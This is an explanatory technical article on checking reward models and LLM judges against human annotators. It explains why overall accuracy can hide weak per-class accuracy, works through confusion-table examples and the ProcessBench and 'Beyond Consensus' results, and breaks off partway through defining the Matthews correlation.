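# Checking a Reward Model Against Human Annotators: Overall Accuracy, Per-Class Accuracy and Spot Checks

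## Reward models, human labels and the four possible outcomes

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores another system's outputs, most often a language model's answers to prompts, as a substitute for human judgment. Developers build reward models because people cannot read everything a system produces. The reward model learns from annotators' judgments of a limited set of outputs, then scores the rest. To test whether it can replace the annotators, developers run it on outputs that annotators have judged and count how often its verdicts match theirs.

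The best-known use of a reward model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a language model generates answers, a reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares the reward model to the environment in ordinary reinforcement learning, except that its rewards come from human preferences. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, lists other uses: developers filter training data by score, and in best-of-N sampling a system generates N answers to one prompt and returns the one with the highest score.

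### Learning from pairs

Most reward models for language models learn from comparisons. An annotator reads two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one. To turn many such choices into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that statisticians have long applied to the ranking of sports teams:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(s(a) − s(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

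Here s(a) and s(b) are the scores of the two outputs, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training makes the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is −log σ(s(chosen) − s(rejected)), which is about 0.13 when the chosen output leads by two points and about 2.13 when it trails by two.

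Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) spell out the formula's assumptions about annotators in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. Every output has a fixed underlying value. Each annotator adds a personal bias to the value of each output and picks the output with the higher total. The difference between the biases on two outputs follows a logistic distribution. (A normal distribution gives a slightly different formula, the Thurstone model.) Sun and colleagues also point out that the data are sparse. In a public arena where people compare chatbots, each of 130 chatbots took part in more than 26,000 comparisons on average, whereas annotators typically compare a given output with another only once. A reward model therefore has to predict scores from features of the text, and it is not guaranteed to predict well on texts unlike those it learned from.

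The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score leaves each probability unchanged. Scores from such a model therefore have no fixed zero, and a single score has no meaning in isolation. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, give the example of a score of −14.5, which can be interpreted only by comparing it with the scores of other outputs for the same prompt.

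### Learning from ratings and yes/no labels

Annotators can also judge outputs one at a time, for instance by rating each from 1 to 5. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers most commonly convert such ratings into pairs, which discards the size of the gap between two ratings. Meta kept the gap as an extra term in the penalty for its language model Llama 2, but dropped the term for Llama 3 after seeing its benefit shrink.

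With yes/no labels, the model learns to predict the probability p that an output is labeled "yes". The usual penalty, binary cross-entropy, is −log p for an output labeled "yes" and −log(1 − p) for one labeled "no". This training doesn't require a second output for the same prompt.

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA built a reward model of this type. It receives a prompt, an output and a named principle, such as clarity, and its score is the log-probability of the word "Yes" minus the log-probability of the word "No". They preferred yes/no labels to a five-point scale because annotators differ over what separates a 3 from a 4. A language model extracted the training labels from annotators' written comments. Three volunteers checked 126 of these extractions, and their majority view matched the extracted label in 88.9% of cases.

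Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model that ranks outputs correctly is good enough for optimisation, so the choice between the Bradley-Terry formula and an ordinary yes/no classifier matters less than it might seem. This seems right for picking the best of several answers, but correct ranking is not enough for pass-or-fail verdicts, which also require knowing how far down the ranking the acceptable outputs go.

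### Attribute scores, step scores and LLM judges

Some reward models give an output a separate score for each attribute, such as factual accuracy or style. Reward models also differ in whether they score the finished answer (outcome reward models) or each step of the reasoning that leads to it (process reward models). Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) note in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that language models can reach a correct final answer through faulty reasoning. Process reward models are meant to catch those cases. To check one, annotators have to label individual steps, because a label on the whole answer doesn't show which step was wrong.

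An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to grade outputs. The prompt contains the grading instructions and the output, and the reply contains a grade or a choice, often with an explanation. Developers can use these grades as the training reward, as they would a reward model's scores, without first training the judge on annotators' labels. The literature does not keep the two terms separate. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) classifies LLM judges as "generative reward models", and its broadest definition of a reward model also includes hand-written rules.

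Results for trained reward models do not transfer to general models used as judges, or vice versa. Malik and colleagues gave both kinds the same test, in which a model mostly has to pick the one acceptable answer out of four. The best trained reward model averaged 84.1 out of 100 over six domains, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model from Google used as a judge, averaged 79.5. In mathematics, Gemini scored higher, with 89.8 against 77.6 for the trained model. These are models from 2025, so the gap may not have lasted.

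### From a score to a verdict

In the simplest case, a human label is positive if the annotators find the desired quality in the output and negative if they don't. To compare a reward model's score with this label, we first convert the score to a pass or a fail using a threshold. An output passes if its score is at or above the threshold. With a threshold of 1.5, an output that scores 2.1 passes and one that scores 0.8 fails.

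Ranking tests like that of Malik and colleagues use no threshold, so their accuracy figures measure something different from accuracy at a threshold. Suppose a good output scores 4, a bad one scores 2, and the threshold is 1. The model ranks the pair correctly but still passes the bad output.

For a reward model trained to answer "Yes" or "No", the natural threshold is a probability of one half, where the log-probabilities of the two answers are equal. A model trained on pairs has no natural threshold. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends calibrating its scores into probabilities before using them to accept or reject outputs.

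Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, instead change the annotation task by letting annotators reject all the outputs. The model treats this "outside option" as one more candidate with its score fixed at zero, so the score of any real output equals the log-odds that an annotator would choose it over rejecting everything. An output that scores above zero counts as acceptable. The standard that zero represents depends on the prompt, and it can be stricter for a factual question than for a request for a poem.

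The threshold is a choice, whatever its origin, and moving it changes the verdicts but not the scores. Raising it can only turn passes into rejections, so it catches at least as many bad outputs but may also reject more good ones. An LLM judge that grades from 1 to 10 also needs a threshold, because somebody has to decide whether a 6 is a pass. When the prompt asks the judge for a yes or no instead, the wording of the question affects how strict the judge is, much as a threshold would.

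### Labels that played no part in training

The comparison needs human-labelled outputs that the developers did not use in training. A model can reproduce the labels it was trained on and still fail on new outputs, so agreement on the training set doesn't show that it generalizes. Labels used to choose the threshold are also unsuitable, because the threshold was fitted to them.

New outputs are also the ones on which the scores will matter. Pan and colleagues observe that even a small change of wording produces a text that was probably not in the reward model's training data, and that reinforcement learning moves a system's outputs progressively further from that data. For their benchmark, Wang and colleagues collected annotations on outputs that had never been used for training, and kept only the labels on which all three annotators agreed. Malik and colleagues took about 70% of their prompts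 from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots, and checked the prompts for overlap with twenty widely used tests.

When annotators choose among outputs instead of labeling each one, researchers can sometimes derive labels from those choices. If the annotator chose an output, Rho and Lee add it to the test set as a positive. If the annotator rejected every output, they add them all as negatives. With four outputs on the screen, one acceptance yields one positive label and one refusal yields four negative ones, so the class balance (the proportion of positive to negative labels) depends partly on how many outputs the annotator sees at once. Rho and Lee acknowledge that a single annotator's choice is a noisy proxy for what annotators in general would accept. More broadly, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), preference labels are not ground truth in the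 way that answers to mathematical problems are. The comparison between reward model and annotator still uses the human label as its reference.

### The two-by-two table

Each output falls into one of four groups, depending on the annotators' label and the model's verdict. If the two match, the output is a correct pass or a correct rejection. A false rejection is an output that the model rejects but the annotators label positive, and a false pass is one that the model passes but the annotators label negative.

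In a hypothetical example, annotators label 1,000 outputs, 925 as positive and 75 as negative. The reward model passes 888 of the positives and rejects 19 of the negatives. That leaves 925 − 888 = 37 false rejections and 75 − 19 = 56 false passes.

| | Model passes | Model rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human label positive | 888 correct passes | 37 false rejections | 925 |
| Human label negative | 56 false passes | 19 correct rejections | 75 |
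| Total | 944 | 56 | 1,000 |

(That the model rejects 56 outputs in all, and also wrongly passes 56, is a coincidence of the example.)

Every rate in common use is a ratio of entries in this table. The rates differ in the total by which one divides.

| Rate | Other names | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | accuracy, raw agreement | (correct passes + correct rejections) / all outputs | 907 / 1,000 = 90.7% |
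| Accuracy on positives | true positive rate, sensitivity, recall | correct passes / human-labelled positives | 888 / 925 = 96.0% |
| Accuracy on negatives | true negative rate, specificity | correct rejections / human-labelled negatives | 19 / 75 = 25.3% |
| False rejection rate | false negative rate | false rejections / human-labelled positives | 37 / 925 = 4.0% |
| False pass rate | false positive rate | false passes / human-labelled negatives | 56 / 75 = 74.7% |
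| Precision | positive predictive value | correct passes / all passes | 888 / 944 = 94.1% |

Accuracy on positives and the false rejection rate add up to 100% because both are shares of the same 925 good outputs. The same holds for accuracy on negatives and the false pass rate. Precision divides by a column total, so it is the share of the model's passes that the annotators would endorse, whereas accuracy on positives is the share of good outputs that the model passes.

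### Which class counts as positive

"Positive" here always means that the output has the desired quality. Rho and Lee also use it this way, with "acceptable" as the positive class. Much of the safety literature uses "positive" for the undesired outcome because it focuses on detecting violations. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026), which covers systems that predict risky behaviour in AI agents, labels risk as 1 and its absence as 0, so a false positive is a false alarm. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) and *UniGuard* (2026), a study of a safety classifier, also treat "unsafe" as positive. All three papers concern safety filters and predictors, not reward models, but anyone who checks a reward model for safety will encounter their terminology.

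The reversal swaps the names of the two errors and of the two class accuracies. In the example, the 56 false passes become false negatives and the 37 false rejections become false positives. Recall drops from 96.0% to 25.3%, although no verdict has changed. Only overall accuracy stays the same. A paper's subject doesn't determine which convention it follows. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025), on safety prediction for machines that steer by camera images, uses "false positive" for an unsafe situation that the predictor classes as safe. Comparing published recalls or false positive rates therefore requires checking which label is coded as 1 in each paper.

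## Why overall accuracy can hide a weak class

In the example of 1,000 outputs, the reward model agrees with the annotators 90.7% of the time but rejects only 19 of the 75 outputs they labeled negative. Overall accuracy hides this weakness because it is an average of the accuracies on the two classes, weighted by each class's share of the outputs, and the negative class makes up only 7.5% of them.

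### The accuracy identity

Let π be the share of outputs with a positive label, a₊ the accuracy on positives and a₋ the accuracy on negatives. Among N outputs, πN are positive, and the model passes a share a₊ of them. The other (1 − π)N are negative, and the model rejects a share a₋ of those. Adding up the correct verdicts and dividing by N gives

overall accuracy = π × a₊ + (1 − π) × a₋

In the example this is 0.925 × 0.960 + 0.075 × 0.253 = 0.888 + 0.019 = 0.907.

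The identity holds for any model and any set of labels, because it only sorts the correct verdicts by label. A one-point change in accuracy on positives moves overall accuracy by 0.925 points, while the same change on negatives moves it by 0.075. If the model also passed the 19 bad outputs it now rejects, it would catch no bad outputs at all, but its overall accuracy would fall only from 90.7% to 88.8%. Passing 19 more good outputs would offset that loss.

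A rule that passes every output is 100% accurate on positives and 0% accurate on negatives, but its overall accuracy is 92.5%, which is higher than the model's. The rule makes 75 errors. Each rejection by the model either removes one of those errors or adds a new one, and here 19 rejections remove an error while 37 add one, so the model makes 93. A model therefore has higher overall accuracy than this rule only if more than half of its rejections are right.

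The model may still have learned something about which outputs are bad. About 34% of the outputs it rejects are bad (19 of 56), compared with 7.5% of the whole set, so a person looking for bad outputs would find them faster by starting with the rejected ones. Overall accuracy doesn't reflect this difference.

The same baseline determines how much a reader can infer from overall accuracy alone. The lowest accuracy on negatives that is compatible with a given overall accuracy A is the one that results if the model passes every good output:

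lowest possible a₋ = (A − π) / (1 − π), or zero if A is below π

If 75 of 1,000 outputs are bad, an overall accuracy of 90.7% doesn't guarantee that the reward model catches any of them. The model could reach that figure by passing 907 of the 925 good outputs and rejecting none of the bad ones, or by passing 832 good outputs and rejecting all 75 bad ones. With this class balance, overall accuracy has to reach 96.25% to guarantee that the model catches at least half of the bad outputs. An overall accuracy of 99% guarantees that it catches about 87% of them.

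### The argument, premise by premise

The case against relying on overall accuracy has three premises:

1. Overall accuracy is the average of the two class accuracies, weighted by the class shares.
2. In the set of outputs under test, one label is much more common than the other.
3. The model is accurate on the common label and inaccurate on the rare one.
4. Therefore the model's overall accuracy is high although it fails on most outputs with the rare label.

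Premise 1 is arithmetic. Premises 2 and 3 are claims about a particular data set and a particular model, and either can be false. Premises 1 and 2 alone support the weaker conclusion that high overall accuracy does not establish that the model can handle the rare label. That is enough reason to ask for per-class accuracy. Premise 3 is needed only for the stronger claim that a given model is weak on the rare label.

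Developers can make premise 2 false by testing on equal numbers of good and bad outputs. The example model would then score 0.5 × 96.0% + 0.5 × 25.3%, or about 61%, which is too low to call it accurate. A balanced test reveals the weakness, but it doesn't measure how often the model will be right on the usual mix of outputs.

Premise 3 can result from the way models learn from yes/no labels. If 92.5% of the training labels are positive and the model finds nothing in the texts to separate good outputs from bad, it minimizes binary cross-entropy by giving every output a 0.925 probability of being good. With a threshold of 0.5, it then passes everything. A model that does find some evidence starts from the same probability. Because good outputs outnumber bad ones by about 12.3 to 1, a well-calibrated model passes outputs with only weak signs of a fault and rejects those whose features are more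 than 12.3 times as common among bad outputs as among good ones.

That explanation does not cover LLM judges, which developers typically use without training them on such labels. For them premise 3 needs direct evidence.

### LLM judges on feedback for student programs

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested 14 general language models as judges in *Beyond Consensus*, on a task with nearly the same class balance as the example. They used 366 faulty Python programs that high-school students had submitted for 69 assignments. A language model received each program with its problem description and test cases, and returned a corrected program with comments for the student, each tied to a line number. Human experts labeled every comment from six such models as valid or invalid.

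The experts counted a comment as valid if it identified a mistake, suggested a fix, proposed an improvement in code quality or explained the code. Invalid comments made a wrong suggestion or referred to code that wasn't in the student's program. The labels for one of the six models came from an earlier data set, and those for the other five took an estimated 200 hours. The experts labeled 5,520 comments valid and 453 invalid, so 7.6% were invalid.

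Each judge received the student's program, the corrected version, the comments and the test results, with a prompt to find the student's mistakes, compare them with the corrections, and then classify each comment. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but typically rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Jain and colleagues call this an agreeableness bias.

Overall accuracy hides this problem well. By the identity, a judge with class accuracies of exactly 96% and 25% would agree with the experts on 90.6% of the comments. A judge that accepted every comment would agree with them on 92.4%.

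Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 53.5% of the invalid comments, the highest rate of the 14 judges, and accepted 83.8% of the valid ones, the lowest. By the identity, its overall accuracy would be about 81.5%, nine points below the 96%/25% judge, so a developer who chose judges by overall accuracy would discard the one that catches the most invalid comments. That might be the right decision, since Gemini 2.5 Pro would catch about 130 more invalid comments than the 96%/25% judge but wrongly reject about 670 more valid ones. The developer needs both class accuracies to weigh that tradeoff.

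#### Combining the judges

A majority vote among the 14 judges was no better than a typical single judge at rejecting invalid comments. The ensemble accepted a comment if at least 8 judges did, and it rejected 19.2% of the invalid ones.

The reason is that the judges miss the same comments. About a quarter of the invalid comments were missed by all 14 judges (26% in the paper's text, 29% in a figure caption), and only 2% were caught by all 14. If each judge had independently caught a quarter of the invalid comments, only about 1.8% would have been missed by all 14 (0.75^14 ≈ 0.018).

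Jain and colleagues did better with a minority veto, which rejects a comment if at least four judges object. It accepted 95.5% of the valid comments but rejected only 30.9% of the invalid ones, and choosing the threshold of four depended on human labels.

#### Estimating a system's quality from a judge's verdicts

The purpose of the study was to find out whether judges can estimate what share of a system's comments is valid, so that developers can compare new models without new annotation. If g is the true share, the share that a judge accepts is, on average,

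share accepted = g × a₊ + (1 − g) × (1 − a₋)

The example model, which has the same kind of imbalance, accepts 94.4% of outputs when 92.5% are good. The error is small because the false rejections cancel most of the false passes. But if the same model graded a system whose outputs were good only 60% of the time, it would accept 87.5% of that system's outputs. A lenient judge can therefore look reliable when it grades good systems but badly overrate a poor one. It also understates the differences between systems. Here, a gap of 32.5 points in true quality shrinks to about 7 points in the judge's estimates.

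The judges' estimates in the study were too high on the whole and varied a lot. For one system, Qwen Coder Plus, they ranged from 75.2% to 97.6%, while the experts' figure was 92.8%. Part of the noise came from formatting. Judges returned no usable verdict in 9.7% of cases, for instance because they reworded the comment they were supposed to classify. Automatic repairs reduced this to 3.5%.

Jain and colleagues then used the equation in reverse, fitting each judge's class accuracies and each system's true share together to reproduce the observed acceptance rates, with human labels for some of the systems. Without any human labels, the largest error was 15.8 points. With labels for one system, the method matched the best ensemble, and with labels for five, the largest error on the remaining system fell to 1.2 points. The fit worked best when it weighted errors in the judges' accuracy on negatives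 ten times as heavily as errors in their accuracy on positives. The method assumes that a judge's class accuracies stay the same from one system to the next, which Jain and colleagues call a strong assumption.

The study covers one task, and its newest judges date from 2025, so the percentages may differ for current models. But it measured the low accuracy on negatives against many expert labels, and found it in judges from several companies.

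### Trained reward models on ProcessBench

For trained reward models, the clearest per-class figures come from mathematics. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 step-by-step solutions that twelve open language models wrote. The grade-school problems come from GSM8K, and the competition problems, which go up to Olympiad level, come from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH.

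Annotators with doctoral-level expertise marked the first wrong step in each solution or declared every step correct. They stopped at the first error because later steps can follow correctly from a wrong number, which makes it debatable whether those steps are right. The researchers kept a solution only if three annotators gave the same answer, adding up to two more annotators when the first three disagreed. They dropped about 30% of the solutions under this rule.

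The researchers sampled equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers. The step labels were less balanced, because many solutions reached the right answer through a faulty step. This happened in 3.5% of the solutions with right answers in GSM8K and 51.8% of those in Omni-MATH. As a result, GSM8K had 193 correct and 207 erroneous solutions, and Omni-MATH had 241 and 759.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, report results for a process reward model that learned from PRM800K, a public collection of human labels on individual steps. On GSM8K the model handled 95.3% of the correct solutions and 53.1% of the erroneous ones properly. On Omni-MATH, the hardest set, the figures were 86.1% and 29.8%. (Elsewhere the same paper prints 86.3%, as do Zheng and colleagues, and this fits the count of 241 correct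 solutions better.)

The model's overall accuracy, computed from these rates and the class sizes, is 73.5% on GSM8K and about 43% on Omni-MATH. The weakness is visible in the Omni-MATH figure because more than three quarters of the solutions there are erroneous. If 92.5% of the solutions had been correct, the same two class accuracies would have given an overall accuracy of about 82%.

#### What the erroneous class demands

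The two percentages measure tasks of different difficulty. The model has to accept every step of a correct solution, but in an erroneous one it has to identify the first wrong step. ProcessBench counts flagging any other step as a failure, even though the model would still have rejected the solution. The 29.8% is therefore a lower bound on the model's pass-or-fail accuracy on negatives.

Erroneous solutions in Omni-MATH have 8.6 steps on average, so picking a step at random from one of them would locate the error only about one time in eight. People also found erroneous solutions harder to judge. Among the solutions that stayed in the set, the first three annotators agreed immediately on 80.1% of the correct ones and 47.8% of the erroneous ones. Some of the gap between the classes therefore comes from the difficulty of the task rather than from the reward model, but the published figures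 don't show how much.

#### How the training labels affect the gap

Having people label each step of a solution is expensive, so many developers use software instead. The software has a language model complete the solution several times from a given step and checks how often the final answer is right. A wrong step can still lead to a right answer, and the software then labels that step as correct.

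Zhang and colleagues trained the same base model on Math-Shepherd, a public collection of such labels. On Omni-MATH, the resulting reward model accepted 95.0% of the correct solutions but located the error in only 4.0% of the erroneous ones, which is very close to the pass-everything rule. In a set with 92.5% correct solutions, its overall accuracy would be 88%, higher than that of the model trained on human labels.

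The same team also combined its two automated sources of labels, keeping only the training examples on which the completion method and an LLM judge agreed about where the error was. The largest model trained this way, with 72 billion parameters, reached 78.8% accuracy on correct solutions and 64.8% on erroneous ones in Omni-MATH. By January 2025, a trained reward model had already reduced the gap between the two accuracies on the hardest set from more than 50 points to 14, though its accuracy on correct solutions was somewhat lower.

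#### Figures from 2026

In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model without any labels on steps or final answers. They inserted marks for "correct" and "incorrect" after the steps of a solution, measured the probability a language model gave these marks, and trained the reward model to prefer the most plausible position for the first error. On GSM8K it got 89% of the correct solutions and 44% of the erroneous ones right. On Omni-MATH it was weak on both classes, at 48% and 34%. The researchers acknowledge that the method may lag behind the best supervised models on this kind of test, so these figures may not be the best achievable in 2026.

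A single summary score can hide a weak class even when it combines the accuracies of both classes. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares variants of its model by a single ProcessBench score each, and the full version scores 65.8. If this is the benchmark's usual score, the harmonic mean of accuracy on correct and erroneous solutions, the model could be 65.8% accurate on both classes, or 95% accurate on correct solutions and about 50% on erroneous ones.

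### The weak class is not always the negative one

The identity applies to good outputs as well as bad ones. Some models tested on ProcessBench fail in the opposite direction, and the table below compares them with the models above. The first two columns of percentages are for the easiest set and the last two are for the hardest. Zheng and colleagues tested the LLM judges, Gadetsky and colleagues tested the model trained without labels, and Zhang and colleagues reported the remaining rows.

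| Model | Kind | GSM8K, correct | GSM8K, erroneous | Omni-MATH, correct | Omni-MATH, erroneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on human step labels | reward model | 95.3% | 53.1% | 86.1% | 29.8% |
| Trained on Math-Shepherd labels | reward model | 95.9% | 46.4% | 95.0% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | reward model | 97.9% | 78.7% | 78.8% | 64.8% |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | reward model | 44.0% | 51.2% | 19.1% | 23.1% |
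| Trained without labels (2026) | reward model | 89% | 44% | 48% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | LLM judge | 100.0% | 7.7% | 98.3% | 0.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LLM judge | 6.2% | 44.4% | 0.8% | 32.0% |
| o1-mini | LLM judge | 97.9% | 88.9% | 91.7% | 74.8% |

Llama-3.1-8B, a small general model, flagged nearly every solution as erroneous, including more than nine out of ten correct ones. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a model of similar size, accepted nearly every solution. Among the trained reward models, EurusPRM-Stage2 did slightly worse on correct solutions than on erroneous ones, even though the erroneous ones are harder.

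The weak class can also change with the test problems. The judge QwQ-32B-Preview scored 95.3% on correct GSM8K solutions and 81.6% on erroneous ones. On OlympiadBench, which has harder problems, it scored 54.6% on correct solutions and 61.4% on erroneous ones. Class accuracies on easy problems are therefore a poor guide to which class will be weaker on hard ones.

Overall accuracy hides weakness on the rare label, whichever label that is. In a set with 92.5% good solutions, Llama-3.1-8B with its GSM8K rates would have an overall accuracy of about 9%, so its excessive strictness would be obvious. Such strictness is hidden when most answers are bad. Suppose that testers deliberately provoke a chatbot into bad answers, and annotators label 950 of 1,000 answers negative. A model that rejects everything would then have an overall accuracy of 95%, although it would never recognize an acceptable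 answer.

### Do preference pairs avoid the problem?

Many tests of reward models use pairs of outputs and count how often the model ranks the annotators' choice higher. If the order within the pairs is random, the better output comes first in about half of them, so a rule that always picks the first output is right about 50% of the time. Overall accuracy is still the weighted average of the class accuracies, with "first is better" and "second is better" as the two classes and a weight of one half for each. A failure in one class therefore lowers overall accuracy by up to 50 points, so the overall figure cannot hide it.

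This objection is correct about order, and it is a good reason to randomize the order when an LLM judge reads both outputs at once. (Order makes no difference to a reward model that scores each output separately.) But randomizing the order balances only the order. Suppose that annotators prefer the longer output in 800 of 1,000 pairs. A model that always picks the longer output then has a pairwise accuracy of 80%, though it is wrong on all 200 pairs in which annotators prefer the shorter one. It works like the pass-everything rule, but with length in place of the label. The baseline here is 80%, so comparing a model's score with 50% would make the model look better than it is.

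In general, for any division of the test into groups,

overall accuracy = sum over all groups of (share of the group × accuracy in the group)

and a small group with low accuracy will hardly affect the total. Random order does not protect against this, nor does a test with more than two candidates. In RewardBench 2, with four candidates for most prompts, random guessing earns only about 25%, so constant answers do poorly. Yet the trained reward model that beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on average was well behind it in mathematics. Someone who needs a reward model for mathematics and looks only at the averages will choose the wrong one.

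#### The level of the scores

Pairwise accuracy also leaves out whether scores mean the same thing from one prompt to the next. Suppose a reward model gives these scores to four outputs, two for each of two prompts:

| | Good output | Bad output |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 4 | 2 |
| Prompt B | 1 | −1 |

The reward model's pairwise accuracy is 100%, but no single threshold correctly classifies all four outputs. The threshold has to be above 2 to reject the bad output for prompt A, and it then also rejects the good output for prompt B. The preference labels don't determine where to set the threshold, since both outputs in a pair may be unacceptable.

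Success at picking the best of several outputs also doesn't show that a model recognizes faults. Zhang and colleagues compared reward models by having them choose among eight solutions to each problem, and counted a choice as correct if the final answer was correct. The choices averaged 65.9% accuracy with a model trained on labels from the completion method and 64.9% with one trained on human step labels. On ProcessBench the order was reversed and the gap was much larger: the harmonic mean of the class accuracies averaged 40.1 for the first model and 56.5 for the second. The selection test counts a solution with the right answer and faulty reasoning as correct, so it doesn't penalize a model for overlooking such faults.

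Gan and colleagues similarly found that a variant of their model trained only on final answers was almost as good as the full version at picking solutions (74.2 against 74.4), but scored 9.6 points lower on ProcessBench.

Gadetsky and colleagues, however, conclude from results of this kind that a reward model's direct accuracy is an incomplete guide to its usefulness. Their reward model was mediocre at locating errors, but it did about as well as supervised models at choosing among eight solutions, and it also worked as a training signal. Their conclusion seems right, so a weak class does not necessarily make a reward model unsuitable. A developer who only needs the best of eight solutions can tolerate a model that misses many faults, provided it still ranks sound solutions higher. If the developer uses the same model to decide whether a solution is good enough to use at all, its accuracy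 on negatives matters directly.

### When overall accuracy is the right figure

There is one situation in which overall accuracy is exactly what a developer should look at. Let each false rejection cost an amount r and each false pass an amount f. The average cost per output is then

cost = r × π × (1 − a₊) + f × (1 − π) × (1 − a₋)

If the two errors are equally harmful, so that r = f, the right-hand side reduces to r × (1 − overall accuracy). The model with the highest overall accuracy then does the least harm, provided the test set has the same class balance as the outputs the developer will use the model on. Under these conditions, low accuracy on a rare class is not a defect, because errors on that class are rare and no worse than other errors.

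Both conditions hold if, for example, a developer filtering a large pool of training examples considers it equally bad to lose a good example and to keep a bad one, and draws the test set at random from that pool. Then 90.7% is worse than 92.5%, and the sensible decision is to keep every example and not use the reward model, at least at that threshold.

The ranking can change if one kind of error is worse than the other. Compared with passing everything, the example model prevents 19 false passes and causes 37 false rejections. It is therefore worth using if a false pass is more than 37/19, or about 1.95, times as bad as a false rejection. Where a bad output can do real damage, the ratio may well be far higher, and the model is then clearly the better choice despite its lower overall accuracy.

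A reward model's overall accuracy on a test set can differ from its accuracy in use if the two have different mixes of good and bad outputs. Benchmark designers often choose the mix deliberately. ProcessBench, for example, has equal numbers of right and wrong final answers. The mix also shifts when developers replace or retrain the system producing the outputs. The example model, which is right on 96.0% of good outputs and 25.3% of bad ones, has an overall accuracy of 67.7% if 60% of the outputs are good, and 95.3% if 99% are good.

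A reader who knows both class accuracies can recalculate overall accuracy for a new class balance, which the overall figure alone doesn't allow. The result is reliable only if the class accuracies stay the same. On harder problems, the accuracy of the reward model trained on human step labels fell from 53.1% to 29.8% on erroneous solutions, so checking a model on different material requires new human labels as well as new class weights.

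## Single figures that combine the two class accuracies

Developers comparing many reward models, or many thresholds for one model, usually want a single number to sort them by. Statisticians have proposed many such summaries, each of which discards some of the information in the two-by-two table. They can give very different values for the same verdicts, as the example of 1,000 outputs shows (888 correct passes, 37 false rejections, 56 false passes and 19 correct rejections).

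### Precision, F1 and macro-F1

Precision is the share of the outputs passed by the model that the annotators also pass. It doesn't account for the outputs the model rejects, so a model that passes one good output and rejects the other 999 has a precision of 100%. Precision also depends on the class balance. The example model's precision of 94.1% is only slightly better than the 92.5% it would get by passing every output.

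F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and accuracy on positives. (The harmonic mean of x and y is 2xy / (x + y), and it lies closer to the smaller number than the ordinary average does.) In counts,

F1 = 2 × correct passes / (2 × correct passes + false passes + false rejections)

Correct rejections don't appear in the F1 formula. The example model has an F1 of 1,776/1,869 = 95.0%, and the rule that passes everything has 96.1%, so F1 ranks the useless rule above the model, as overall accuracy does. F1 also depends on which class counts as positive. If bad outputs are the positive class, correct rejections replace correct passes in the formula, and the same verdicts have an F1 of 38/131 = 29.0%.

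Macro-F1 is the plain average of these two F1 scores, which is 62.0% in the example. It doesn't depend on which class is called positive, but both scores still change with the class balance.

### Averages of the class accuracies

Balanced accuracy and Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing, use only the two class accuracies:

balanced accuracy = (a₊ + a₋) / 2

J = a₊ + a₋ − 1 = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1

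The example model has a balanced accuracy of 60.7% and a J of 0.213. Passing everything, rejecting everything and tossing a coin all give 50% and 0. Because J is a rescaled balanced accuracy, the two always rank models in the same order.

Neither figure changes with the class balance if the class accuracies stay the same. Balanced accuracy is the overall accuracy the model would have on equal numbers of good and bad outputs. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) calls it macro recall and describes it as overall accuracy calibrated for class balance.

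Neither figure shows which class has the lower accuracy. A model has a balanced accuracy of 60.7% if it is 96.0% accurate on positives and 25.3% on negatives, if those two figures are reversed, or if it is 60.7% accurate on each class. In the example, these three models would wrongly reject 37, 691 and 364 good outputs, respectively.

The harmonic mean of the class accuracies, 2a₊a₋ / (a₊ + a₋), penalizes a gap between the classes more heavily. It is zero if the model gets every item in either class wrong, and 40.1% for the example model. It doesn't show which class is weak either. Comparing it with chance can also mislead, because a coin toss is 50% accurate on both classes and so scores 50%, more than the example model, even though the model's rejections carry information and the coin's don't.

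ProcessBench calls this harmonic mean "F1". Unlike the ordinary F1, it does not use precision or depend on the class balance. For the example model, the ordinary F1 is 95.0% and the ProcessBench F1 is 40.1%, so ProcessBench F1 scores cannot be compared with those from studies that use the usual definition.

### Cohen's kappa and the Matthews correlation

Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

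κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement expected if the model kept its pass rate but passed outputs at random. The annotators label 92.5% of the example's outputs positive and the model passes 94.4%, so chance agreement is 0.925 × 0.944 + 0.075 × 0.056 = 0.877. Kappa is then (0.907 − 0.877) / (1 − 0.877), or 0.241 without rounding. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, find kappa easier to interpret through disagreements. Here the model disagrees with the annotators on 9.3% of the outputs, about three quarters of the 12.3% expected by chance.

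The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between labels and verdicts when both are coded as 0 and 1:

MCC = (correct passes × correct rejections − false passes × false rejections) / √(human positives × human negatives × model passes × model rejections)

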